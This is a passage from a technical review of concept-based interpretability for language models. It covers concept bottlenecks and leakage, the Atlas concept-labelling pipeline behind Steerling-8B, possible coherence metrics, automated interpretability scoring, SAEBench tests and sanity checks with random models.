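On the x-rays, joint training gave a typical error of 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On a test with 200 bird species and 112 attributes such as wing colour, the bottleneck misidentified 19.9% of birds, while the ordinary network misidentified 17.5%. But the bottleneck predicted the attributes themselves better than linear probes on the ordinary network did, with an error of 3.1% compared with 9.3%. Training with labels can therefore make a model represent a concept more clearly than it otherwise would.

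The labels also depend on people's decisions. The original bird labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings".

### Leakage

A bottleneck explains a prediction only if each concept value carries information about that concept and nothing else. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed how easily this condition fails in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to detect two concepts in handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that contained no fours or fives. The correct value of both concepts was always "no", so a second network should have done no better than chance at predicting from the two probabilities whether the digit was odd or even, but it was right 69% of the time.

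The probabilities were all low, but not equally low. They depended on how close each image was to looking like a 4 or a 5, and this similarity says something about which digit it was. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define *concept leakage* in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Leakage occurs when

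I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y)

so that the predicted concept reveals more about the answer than the true concept does. A predicted concept can also reveal too much about other concepts.

Missing concepts make leakage worse. Mahinpei and colleagues created a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer was "yes" if at least two were true. They trained a bottleneck with labels for only two of the concepts. When those two disagree, the answer depends on the third, so a model given only their true values can reach an AUC (the chance of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case) of at most 0.875. The bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two concept values must have carried information about the third.

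Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing concept didn't reliably help, because the unit often failed to learn that concept. Steerling-8B also has unlabelled concepts, but its training includes a term that pushes them to carry different information from the labelled ones.

Parisini and colleagues give a medical example of the danger. A model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy might store signs that the cancer has spread in its value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would unknowingly change this hidden information too.

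One remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before using it. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding reduced accuracy to about 50%, as it should, on artificial tasks where the concepts carried no information about the answer. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that a moderate number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can still carry a good deal of information about an image when taken together.

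*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers shouldn't try to remove all leakage. Real concept lists are almost always incomplete, so a model limited to them will often be inaccurate. Espinosa Zarlenga reports that a model can use some leaked information and still respond properly to corrections if its training includes examples in which all the concepts have their true values. This is a good argument for models that people want to correct, but a weaker one for models they want to understand, because a reader can trace an answer to a list of yes-or-no values but not to information hidden in decimals.

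Leakage tests can also mislead. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrained several models with concept labels shuffled between images to make them meaningless. One design stayed almost as accurate, so its accuracy was a poor measure of its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found almost no leakage in another design, but only because that model predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

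Language models can reduce the work of labelling. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT list between 208 and 476 concepts for each text classification task. They scored each concept for each text by the similarity of their embeddings, which are vectors representing meaning. They then set the score to zero if ChatGPT had listed the concept under a class other than the text's correct one. This raised accuracy on film reviews from 90.1% to 94.1%, close to the 94.6% of an ordinary model. But it also put information about the correct class into the concept labels, and a test that compares predicted concepts with those labels would not count this as leakage.

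### The Atlas pipeline

None of these lists is large enough to label the training data of a general language model. Guide Labs wanted concepts for web text, code, mathematics and academic writing, but found no suitable existing library. Some contained only single words, while others covered one narrow task. Still others came from model activations, such as the features of sparse autoencoders, and people might not recognise these as coherent ideas. The company therefore built Atlas, the pipeline that produced Steerling-8B's labels. Madsen and colleagues describe its three stages.

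In the first, they sampled 6.6 million documents and split them into 44 million chunks, typically a few sentences long. An open language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct, tagged each chunk with its topic, purpose, tone and minor details. For example, a passage on finding rare creatures in a Pokémon game got the tags "video-games", "how-to" and "streaks". The team chose this model largely because it kept to the required format, since even a 1% failure rate would have spoiled nearly half a million chunks. This produced about 500 million tags, of which about 14 million were unique.

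In the second stage, the team turned tags into concepts by converting each unique tag into an embedding and grouping the embeddings with k-means. They tried cluster counts from 100 to 100,000 and chose 80,000, because larger numbers began to separate tags that belonged together. A good cluster would contain tags such as "missing pet", "missing dog" and "missing pet incident".

Mistral then rated the coherence of each cluster from 1 to 10. Coherence here means how well a cluster's tags belong together, not how similar a direction's promoted tokens are. To pass, a cluster had to score at least 9 for tags near its centre, 8 for tags at random positions and 7 for tags at its edge. About 17,000 clusters failed, leaving roughly 63,000.

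For each remaining cluster, Mistral read 50 to 100 tags and wrote a short name and a one-sentence description. Many of the resulting concepts were near-duplicates, so the team linked concepts whose descriptions had very similar embeddings and had a language model write one name for each group of linked concepts. The first pass reduced about 62,000 concepts to 39,000, and further passes with looser similarity thresholds left about 33,606. Fixed lists added roughly 80 labels for tone, 38 for demographic references and 8 for topics relevant to AI alignment, for a total of 33,732.

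In the third stage, the team trained a smaller model to apply the labels to the full training corpus of about 11 billion chunks. This step made the labels less accurate. Mistral rated how relevant the labels were to their chunks on a scale from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts 3.50, and the smaller model's predictions 2.94. Madsen and colleagues count any rating of 2 or more as a success, although the judge's instructions define a 2 as a weak or tangential connection. Human raters gave scores about 0.4 points higher on small matched samples.

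### How curated the library is

People chose the documents, the kinds of tag and the thresholds, but an algorithm found the 33,606 content concepts by grouping the data, and a language model then named them. Researchers usually obtain and name the features of a sparse autoencoder in the same way. The mixture of documents largely determined which subjects the concepts cover. Science accounts for 38% of the library, and three branches of mathematics have more than 3,700 concepts.

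Two differences remain. Atlas grouped descriptions of text instead of activations, so its clusters were readable from the start. Its concepts were also named before Steerling-8B was trained, so training could push the model's directions towards them. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, treat supervision as a spectrum and still count labels from a language model as supervised. By that standard Atlas is curated, though the difference between curation and discovery is one of degree.

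The coherence filter affects any comparison between curated and discovered concepts. It removed about a fifth of the clusters, so the curated concepts have passed a test that raw discovered concepts have not. Mistral wrote the tags, rated the clusters, named them and judged the results. If it gives plausible names to meaningless clusters, its ratings may not reveal the problem.

### Whether people recognise the concepts

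Madsen and colleagues therefore tested the names on people. For each concept c, they ranked words by their *lift*:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

A word's lift is how many times as common it is in chunks with the concept as in all chunks. If "colour" made up 0.5% of the words in chunks labelled as British and 0.01% of words overall, its lift would be 50. A minimum count kept out rare words.

In the first phase, nine annotators saw only the highest-ranked words, called *lifted words*, for 100 concepts. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 how well the words formed a recognisable concept. The mean coherence rating across 303 responses was 3.52. Annotators judged the concept recognisable in 55% of responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%. They agreed only moderately, and were unanimous on coherence for 53% of the concepts.

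In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well several names fitted the same words, without knowing where each name came from. Some of the names were distractors taken from similar concepts.

| Source of the name | Mean fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Human annotators | 3.50 |
| Concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| Nearby concept in a subject classification | 2.08 |

The gap between the real names and the distractors shows that the raters weren't approving every plausible name. In direct comparisons, the Atlas name beat a human one 62% of the time. Its advantage was larger for concepts with clearer word lists, which suggests the language model was naming real patterns.

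However, this phase covered only 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the library. The annotators who wrote the human names had seen only the lifted words and may have lacked expertise in the subject, so the result doesn't show that Mistral names concepts better than an expert would.

The first phase is more informative about coherence. Even after a filter with strict thresholds, annotators found a recognisable concept in only slightly more than half of their responses. This may be partly because the word lists leave out the context that the tags describe. The sample took ten concepts from each of the nine largest subject areas and ten from the rest, so its averages aren't estimates for the whole library. Because annotators never saw the chunks, the study can't show how often the labelling model attaches a well-named concept to the wrong text.

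## Separation, concentration and coherence

Nine annotators could rate word lists for 100 concepts, but Steerling-8B has almost 135,000. Guide Labs therefore needed automated measures to compare the model's curated and discovered concepts. In February 2026 the company introduced three, all based on the model's representations.

Guide Labs defines *separation* as how strongly a concept promotes specific tokens over the rest of the vocabulary. *Concentration* is how sharply that preference peaks on a few tokens, and *coherence* is how similar in meaning the promoted tokens are. The *analytical coherence score* is the harmonic mean of all three.

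A direction that strongly promotes only "supermarket", "ajar" and "Tuesday" has high separation and concentration but low coherence, while one that slightly promotes every word about food is coherent but has low separation and concentration.

### Putting numbers on the definitions

The company defines the measures in words, without formulas. The description of its public code, Guide Labs' *Steerling*, lists benchmark scripts and notebooks for generating text and tracing it to concepts, but nothing for these measures. The August technical paper by Madsen and colleagues used four other metrics. The formulas below therefore only illustrate how the measures could work, and the company's own may differ.

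Let d be a concept's direction and ℓ_y = d · W_y the score it gives to token y. The top tokens are the k with the highest scores, with k = 18 as in most of the company's published lists. Separation could then be a standardised gap:

separation = (average score of the top tokens − average score of the rest) / standard deviation of the rest

Dividing by the standard deviation of the other scores keeps a longer direction from getting a higher value just for being longer. However, the gap is positive for any direction, because the top tokens are the ones with the highest scores. If the scores of Steerling-8B's 100,281 tokens followed a bell curve, as they might for a meaningless direction, the top 18 would still average about 3.8 standard deviations above the rest. Only a gap well above 3.8 would be evidence that the direction really favors certain tokens.

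For concentration, the scores first become probabilities p_y, as they would at the model's output. Their entropy, H = −Σ p_y ln p_y, is zero if one token has all the probability and ln V if all V tokens share it equally. Concentration could be

concentration = 1 − H / ln V

This gives 1 for a single token, 0.75 for 18 equally likely tokens, 0.40 for 1,000 and 0 for the whole vocabulary. A concept with many near-synonyms therefore scores lower than one with few, even if both are equally clear to a person.

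Unlike the standardised gap, concentration depends on the length of the direction. Suppose 18 tokens score 5 and the others score 0. The 18 tokens share under 3% of the probability, and concentration is about 0.01. Doubling the direction's length raises their scores to 10, their share to 80% and concentration to 0.55, without changing the order of the tokens. Madsen and colleagues faced a similar problem in steering, where the same strength shifts token scores more for some concepts than for others. They scaled each direction so that its largest effect on any token was the same for every concept. That would make concentration easier to compare between concepts, but its value would still depend on the size chosen for that effect.

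Coherence could be the average pairwise cosine similarity between the output-matrix rows of the top tokens. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) uses this measure and calls it the Vocabulary Cluster Score. It argues that cosine similarity suits the output matrix because tokens with similar rows get similar scores in any context, so the model treats them as interchangeable. It also warns that similar rows may reflect a shared script or grammatical function rather than a shared meaning.

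This measure depends partly on separation. The rows of the top tokens tend to point partly along d, which makes them somewhat similar to each other. If each row has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with d and the rows are otherwise unrelated, any two have a similarity of 0.5², or 0.25. Embeddings from a separate model would avoid this dependence, but they might handle fragments such as "hasn" badly.

### Why the weakest part dominates

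Suppose a concept scores 0.6 for separation, 0.5 for concentration and 0.2 for coherence. The harmonic mean is

3 / (1/0.6 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.2) = 3 / 8.67 ≈ 0.35

The ordinary average would be 0.43. Raising coherence from 0.2 to 0.3 would lift the harmonic mean to 0.43, while raising separation from 0.6 to 0.7 would lift it only to 0.36.

A harmonic mean is useful when a concept needs separation, concentration and coherence, because one low score pulls the mean down. Madsen and colleagues used it for the same reason to grade steering, with separate scores from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept and for writing quality. Unsteered text averaged 0.033 for the concept and 1.108 for quality. The ordinary average of these scores is 0.57, even though the text almost never mentions the concept, while the harmonic mean is only 0.065.

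However, a difference in the total doesn't show which part caused it. If two concepts both have a separation of 0.6 and a concentration of 0.5, but one has a coherence of 0.3 and the other 0.15, their totals are 0.43 and 0.29. Guide Labs reports a gap of about this size between known and discovered concepts but doesn't break it down, so lower coherence in the narrow sense is only one possible cause.

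The result also depends on how each part fits onto a scale from 0 to 1. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, so a researcher might set negative values to zero or might add 1 and halve the result. Both are reasonable, but they can rank the same two concepts differently:

| | Separation | Concentration | Cosine similarity | Score with similarity unchanged | Score with similarity rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
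| Concept A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Concept B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

### Hard cases

Some of the discovered concepts that Guide Labs published would be hard to score under any formula. For example, "Tab-Indented Code Tokens" promotes tokens made of a tab and a few letters, such as "s", "set", "add" or "final". These tokens have no meaning in common, but they all appear at the start of an indented line of code. Their rows in the output matrix may therefore be similar, while embeddings trained to represent meaning would probably not be similar for these tokens.

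"Second-Person Pronouns Across Languages" may have the reverse problem. Its 18 tokens include "you", "vous", "usted", "Sie" and "вы", which mean nearly the same thing. But a model continuing a French sentence should predict "vous" and not "usted", so the two need different rows in the output matrix. A multilingual embedding would probably give this list a high coherence score, while the output matrix might not. Whether the code tokens or the pronouns seem more coherent could depend entirely on which embeddings a researcher uses.

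"Negation Meets Commerce" is a blend of eight pieces of negative verbs, such as "hasn" and "weren", and ten words such as "supermarket", "affordable" and "delicious". The company's explanation is that the concept represents phrases like "isn't it wonderful". The measures can't test that explanation, and they may not even reveal that the list has two parts. Eighteen tokens make 153 pairs, of which 28 are within the negations, 45 within the shopping words and 80 between the two groups. If similarity is 0.6 within each group and 0 between them, the average is

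(73 × 0.6 + 80 × 0) / 153 ≈ 0.29

This list has two tight themes, which is the pattern expected from polysemanticity. A list with one loose theme, in which every pair had a similarity of 0.29, would get the same coherence score.

Coherence also depends on the number of tokens, k. The top 12 tokens of "Month Names" are the 12 months, but the next six include "Nikon", "Rated" and "Modified". If the months have a similarity of 0.8 with each other and every other pair has 0, coherence is 0.8 with k = 12 and 0.35 with k = 18. A fixed k therefore penalises concepts that have only a few words. The extra tokens may be informative, though. "Nikon", "Modified", "Original" and "Date" could all appear in the data that cameras attach to photographs, so the concept may have more to do with dates in files than with the time of year.

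A trivial concept can also score highly. One discovered concept promotes 18 ways of writing "the" that differ in capitalization and punctuation. It would probably do well on all three measures, but a researcher would learn little from it beyond what a word count would show.

### What the promoted tokens leave out

All three measures describe what a concept adds to the output, and none shows when it is active. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) cites a finding that the features that detect a concept in the input and those that control it in the output are almost entirely different. A feature that detects a concept well could therefore promote no related words and score badly. Conversely, the neuron that responds to both John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel promotes "John" in each case, so its output looks coherent although its inputs are unrelated. The measures also can't reveal gaps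 in activation caused by absorption, even in Steerling-8B, where the projection is exact.

Many meanings also have no token of their own. Madsen and colleagues note that concepts typically span several tokens, which was one of their reasons for building a model that predicts tokens in groups. A feature for the legal term "statute of limitations" might need to promote "statute" at one position and "limitations" two positions later. Projection gives a single list of tokens without their positions, so the two words might seem only loosely related.

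*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a similar case in an image model. The words one feature promoted included "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground". When the researchers strengthened the feature, the model's predictions didn't concentrate on any one word. They concluded that the feature was coherent but that none of the available words described it. That is plausible, but the top ten words also included "rings" and "mouse", so the feature may instead combine several concepts.

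A list of top tokens also omits the tokens whose scores the concept lowers. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the direction for academic and commercial publishing from the output, the scores of unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" rose, because the direction had been lowering them. The team changed its method so that suppressing a concept would lower only the scores of tokens the concept promotes. None of the three definitions covers the tokens a direction lowers, although lowering them is part of how the direction affects predictions.

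Finally, researchers can train a model to promote the right tokens. Steerling-8B's mid-training included four short phases in which Madsen and colleagues added a curated concept's direction to the model's activations. They rewarded the model for putting probability on the concept's lifted tokens, the ones much more common in text with that label than elsewhere. The loss for each position was

−ln(total probability of the lifted tokens)

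Lowering this loss moves probability from the rest of the vocabulary to a chosen set of tokens, which is close to what separation and concentration measure. A good token list for a concept trained this way is therefore partly evidence that the training worked, and weaker evidence that the model would have organised its vocabulary like this without that training.

### Topic models and clusters

Researchers scored word lists by the similarity of their words before language models of this kind existed. A topic model sorts documents into themes and represents each theme by its most typical words. Researchers have long used the average similarity between pairs of these words to check whether they belong together, and *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* adapted its score from that work.

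Word-intrusion tests use people instead. A participant sees several top words from one topic and one word from elsewhere, and has to pick out the intruder. "Supermarket" would be easy to spot among the names of five months. An intruder such as "river" would be harder to spot among a mixture of negations and shopping words, because that list has no single theme. Guessing among six words is right one time in six, so the test has a clear baseline, which average similarity lacks. The study of the Atlas library used a related idea, mixing real names for a word list with distractors.

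Cluster-quality measures come closer to detecting blends. The *silhouette score* of an item is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other members of its cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. It runs from −1 to 1, with higher values for tighter and better-separated clusters. Suppose a researcher splits "Negation Meets Commerce" into its two groups and uses 1 minus the similarity as the distance. Then a is 0.4 and b is 1, for a silhouette of 0.6. The loosely related list with a similarity of 0.29 for every pair would score 0 however the researcher split it. The silhouette can therefore distinguish two lists that have the same average similarity.

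The *Davies-Bouldin index* compares each cluster with the one it is hardest to distinguish from. It divides the sum of the two clusters' internal spreads by the distance between their centres and averages the result over all clusters, so lower is better. Madsen and colleagues used both measures to choose the number of tag clusters for Atlas. The measures worked for large changes in the number of clusters but couldn't reliably distinguish nearby values. The team also used a language model's ratings of the clusters, which levelled off between about 40,000 and 80,000 clusters.

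"Separation" also means something different in clustering, where it is the distance between clusters. In the definition from Guide Labs, it is the gap between a concept's top tokens and the rest of the vocabulary, so two concepts can promote the same tokens and both have high separation. For example, "Cardinal Number Words" and "Quantity & Frequency Adverbs" share 10 of their 18 top tokens, including "five", "twelve" and "sixteen". A library full of near-duplicates could score well on all three measures, because each is computed for one concept at a time.

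### Similar inputs instead of similar outputs

Coherence can also describe the inputs on which a feature is active. Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coherent Representations*, start from a table with one row per sample and one column per feature, where each entry is the feature's strength on the sample. A feature has a centre, the average of its samples weighted towards the strongest, and a variance, the weighted average of their squared distances from that centre:

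variance of feature j = Σᵢ vᵢ ‖centre_j − rᵢ‖²

Here rᵢ is sample i and vᵢ is its weight. A coherent table has low variance for every feature and for every sample, where the variance for a sample is calculated the same way with rows and columns exchanged. It must also satisfy a covering condition: every sample must have a feature that describes it well, and every feature must be needed to describe at least one sample.

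This differs from sparsity, which limits how many samples a feature responds to but not which ones. For example, if three samples lie at positions 0, 1 and 10 on a line, a feature equally active on the first two has its centre at 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, while one equally active on the first and third has its centre at 5 and a variance of 25. Both features are equally sparse because each responds to two samples.

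Gaukstad and colleagues turned the definition into a training loss and tested it on images of the digit 6 at different rotations. With their loss, every feature was selective for the digit's angle, compared with 63% under an L1 penalty. The coherent features were less sparse, with 33% active on a typical image instead of 20%.

They also trained small BERT language models with a vocabulary of 2,000 whole words and 256 features per word. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each feature's ten strongest words shared a category. With the coherence loss, about 88 of the 256 features passed on average, including ones for years, family members and units of measurement. None passed in a version that only required the features to be non-negative. The experiment didn't include a sparsity penalty for comparison, so it doesn't show that coherence works better than sparsity for words. Coherence also doesn't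 guarantee a unique solution. With two rotated digits, some runs kept the digits apart and others merged them into one circle of angles, and both solutions were coherent.

*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) offers a measure, ConceptSim, that researchers can apply after training. It averages the similarity between sentences that activate a concept. It would probably give a low score to the "John" neuron, whose inputs concern password cracking and the Bible. But it could also give an unfairly low score to a feature for British spelling, which should be active on sentences about cricket, tax and gardening alike. Those sentences have little in common except their spelling, although "favour", "colour" and "analyse" make a coherent list of promoted tokens.

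## Scoring features by explanation and by labelled tests

The tokens that a concept promotes give little information about when the concept is active. Researchers test when it is active in two ways. They can describe a feature and check whether the description predicts where the feature is active in new text, or take text labelled for a known concept and check whether any feature matches the labels.

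### From activating text to a score

Automated interpretability uses language models to write descriptions of latents and to test those descriptions, because a dictionary can have millions of latents, too many for people to review. Steven Bills and colleagues introduced the method for neurons in 2023. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to sparse autoencoders and added tests that need less compute.

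They first ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model and recorded where and how strongly each latent was active. For each latent, they prompted Llama 3.1 70B with 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked for a short description. One latent was active in snippets such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and Llama described it as words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. Finally, a language model used the description to predict which of some new snippets activated the latent.

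This last step has several versions. In *simulation*, the original test, the judge predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. In *detection*, the judge reads a whole snippet and decides whether the latent is active anywhere in it. In *fuzzing*, the judge reads a snippet with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the description.

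Detection and fuzzing can give the same description different scores. Suppose a latent is active on "the" in legal documents, and the description is just "the word 'the'". Fuzzing would give this description a high score, because the marked tokens in the activating snippets are all "the". Detection would give it a low score, because almost every snippet contains "the", whether or not it comes from a legal document.

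Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the text. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so the automated scores match human judgement only roughly. Detection cost about $590 for 100,000 features with Llama as the judge, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

The snippets given to the describing model also affect the result. When Llama was given only snippets with the strongest activations, its descriptions were precise but missed many weaker ones. When it was given snippets from the full range, its descriptions covered more activations but were sometimes too vague. In either case, the score depends on both the latent and its description.

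### Hits and false alarms

Suppose a latent is active on British spellings, and its description is "words in British spelling". A judge reads 50 snippets that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't. It answers "active" for 40 of the activating snippets, which are hits, and for 5 of the others, which are false alarms. It has therefore recognised 80% of the activating snippets and rejected 90% of the rest. The average of the two is the *balanced accuracy*:

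½ × (0.80 + 0.90) = 0.85

*Beyond Token Scale* uses the harmonic mean instead, which here is also about 0.85. The two measures differ more when a description is far too broad. If the description were "English text", the judge would answer "active" every time, giving a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and a harmonic mean of 0.

A description that scores 0.85 can still do poorly on ordinary text, because half of the test snippets activate the latent and very few ordinary snippets do. If one snippet in 1,000 does, a million snippets contain 1,000 activating ones, and the judge would find 800 of them. It would also wrongly mark 10% of the other 999,000 as active, which is 99,900 snippets. Fewer than 1% of its "active" answers would be correct. The description would still be useful as a name, but not for finding every place where the latent is active.

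### What triggers a feature and what it causes

Some features are hard to describe by the text that activates them but easy to describe by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. No simple description fitted the text that activated it, and its detection score was only 0.6.

For such features they proposed *intervention scoring*. They generated text with and without an intervention on the feature, and had a language model estimate how probable the description was after reading each version:

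score = average log p(description | altered text) − average log p(description | normal text)

The intervention score is ln 10, or about 2.3, if reading the altered text makes the description ten times as probable. A strong intervention can make a model repeat one word endlessly, which is easy to describe, so Paulo and colleagues compared only interventions that changed the model's predictions by the same amount. Latents from a trained autoencoder scored higher than latents from a random one. Intervention scores also had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so a low fuzzing score doesn't mean a feature has no coherent theme.

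*From Input to Output* (2026) gives each feature separate descriptions of its triggers and its effects. To test the trigger description, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and similar prompts that shouldn't, such as the same sentence with "colour" and with "color". The score combines the share of the first group that activates the feature with the share of the second that doesn't. Another score, from 1 to 5, measures how closely the triggers and effects are related in meaning.

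### Tests that start from labels

Labelled tests reverse the procedure: researchers choose a concept, such as a person's profession, and check how well the dictionary isolates it. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combined six such tests with automated interpretability and a measure of reconstruction, and applied them to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, trained on Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia 160M.

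*Sparse probing* checks whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept. For each of 35 classification tasks, such as recognising a biography as a nurse's, the researchers found the latent whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples and trained a probe on it alone. Probes on a single residual stream dimension were 65% accurate, and all the autoencoders did significantly better.

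A good dictionary can score low because its latents are more specific than the labels. Suppose the label is "starts with L", and the dictionary has one latent for capital L and another for small l, each covering half of the positive examples. A perfect probe on either latent finds half of the positives and rejects all the negatives, so its accuracy is 75% on a balanced test.

The *absorption score* measures how much of a first-letter feature has moved from its main latents into others. A probe trained on labels supplies the direction for, say, "starts with S". If the main latents contribute M along this direction on a given word and other latents contribute A, the score for that word is

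A / (A + M)

On "short", a main latent contributing 0.2 and a "short" latent contributing 0.6 would give 0.75. Karvonen and colleagues report 1 minus the average, so higher scores are better. Unlike the original absorption rate, this version counts partial absorption and works in every layer.

*Disentanglement* tests check whether researchers can change one concept without affecting others. In RAVEL, a test by Jing Huang and colleagues, researchers replace some of the latent strengths on "Paris" with those on "Tokyo". If the edit succeeds, the model places Paris in Japan but still answers that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others. A method trained with labels to find the best directions scored 0.87.

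In *spurious correlation removal*, a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses, but all the professors in its training data are men and all the nurses are women. The researchers switch off the latents most closely linked to gender and test the classifier on balanced data. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 74%, and a classifier trained on balanced data gets 95%, the score is

(74 − 60) / (95 − 60) = 0.4

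*Targeted probe perturbation* applies a similar idea to several classes. If switching off the latents for "dentist" lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 30 points and the other probes' accuracy by an average of 4 points, the score is 0.26.

The last test is *unlearning*. The researchers set latents that are often active in biology texts but rarely elsewhere to negative values, then measure how many questions about dangerous biology the model can still answer. They count only edits that keep the model's accuracy on unrelated subjects above 99%.

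### Which designs win

The rankings depend strongly on the measure. These are the results for dictionaries of 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction (how well the model predicts with the reconstruction in place) | BatchTopK best and Matryoshka fifth of seven when L0 is below 100 |
| Sparse probing with one latent | Matryoshka best at L0 of 40 to 200; ReLU best overall, at L0 above 200 |
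| Absorption | Matryoshka best at L0 of 40 to 200 |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka best at L0 of 40 to 200 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Matryoshka best at L0 of 40 to 200 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Matryoshka best at L0 of 40 to 200 |
| Unlearning | ReLU comparable to the newer designs |

Automated interpretability, the eighth measure, has often not distinguished between designs. A researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected the Matryoshka design, although it led by 30% to 40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal. Its lead on absorption is the less surprising of the two, because its nested loss is meant to reduce absorption.

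Larger dictionaries had better reconstruction, and their individual latents had better interpretability scores, but in most designs the latents matched labelled concepts less well, with worse results on absorption and spurious correlation removal. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that broad features split into narrower ones, which Matryoshka training partly prevents. On Pythia 160M, the Matryoshka advantage on spurious correlation removal disappeared, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and gender less clearly.

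David Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, later audited several of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial data with 16,384 planted features and compared their scores on these measures with how closely their directions matched the planted ones. The rank correlation was between 0.48 and 0.87 for sparse probing of features that the dictionaries could be expected to contain, and −0.03 for targeted probe perturbation with 10 latents switched off.

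When 10 latents were switched off, spurious correlation removal had a correlation of 0.65, but this fell to −0.31 with 50 and −0.64 with 500. Even with 10, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. On Gemma 2 2B, scores on both measures could also fall as an autoencoder learned. Chanin advises against using either measure.

This weakens two of the five Matryoshka wins. SAEBench's main results for spurious correlation removal come from switching off 20 latents, which is between a number at which the score was informative and one at which it was misleading. The wins on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing are safer, though the audit didn't cover absorption and couldn't compare RAVEL with planted features. The most reliable measure was a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, and even that didn't reliably distinguish variants of one design.

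All the labelled tests are also limited as a way to compare discovered concepts with curated ones, because they use curated concepts as the standard and cover only the small part of a dictionary that corresponds to the available labels. A latent for something nobody has labelled can't improve the score, however coherent it is.

### Autoencoders trained on random models

If interpretability scores measure what a model has learned, they should be low for a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents on each original model and on three random versions of it. The first was the model before any training, the second had all its weights replaced by random numbers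 of a similar size, and the third kept the trained token vectors but had random weights elsewhere. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token.

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each autoencoder and judged the descriptions by fuzzing. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

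A model with random weights preserves some of the structure in its input. The same word starts with the same vector each time, and random multiplications turn that vector into a different but still consistent pattern. An autoencoder can therefore learn a latent for "return" from a model that has never learned what the word means. Since the latent does respond to "return", a judge is right to give its description a high score.

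Heap and colleagues compared the complexity of features in the trained and random models, using entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the latents there respond to more abstract properties. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstractness, since a latent that fires on unrelated words would also have high entropy.

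Karvonen and colleagues also compared autoencoders trained on Pythia 1B with autoencoders trained on a random version of the model. Those from the real model had only slightly higher interpretability scores, but they did much better on sparse probing and spurious correlation removal. Labelled tests can therefore reveal a difference that barely shows in average interpretability scores. However, ordinary probes were 84% accurate on the random model, compared with 94% on the real one, so part of the labelled information is in the words themselves.

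### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, restricted the autoencoder and left the language model intact. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B with three kinds of restriction. A *frozen decoder* keeps its random initial directions, and a *frozen encoder* keeps its random initial weights. A *soft-frozen decoder* is trained, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

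| Measure | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results seem to show that random directions do almost as well as learned ones, but the best restricted results come largely from the soft-frozen decoder, which can still learn a good deal. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and u a feature's direction perpendicular to it. The rule allows the latent to move to

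0.8r + 0.6u

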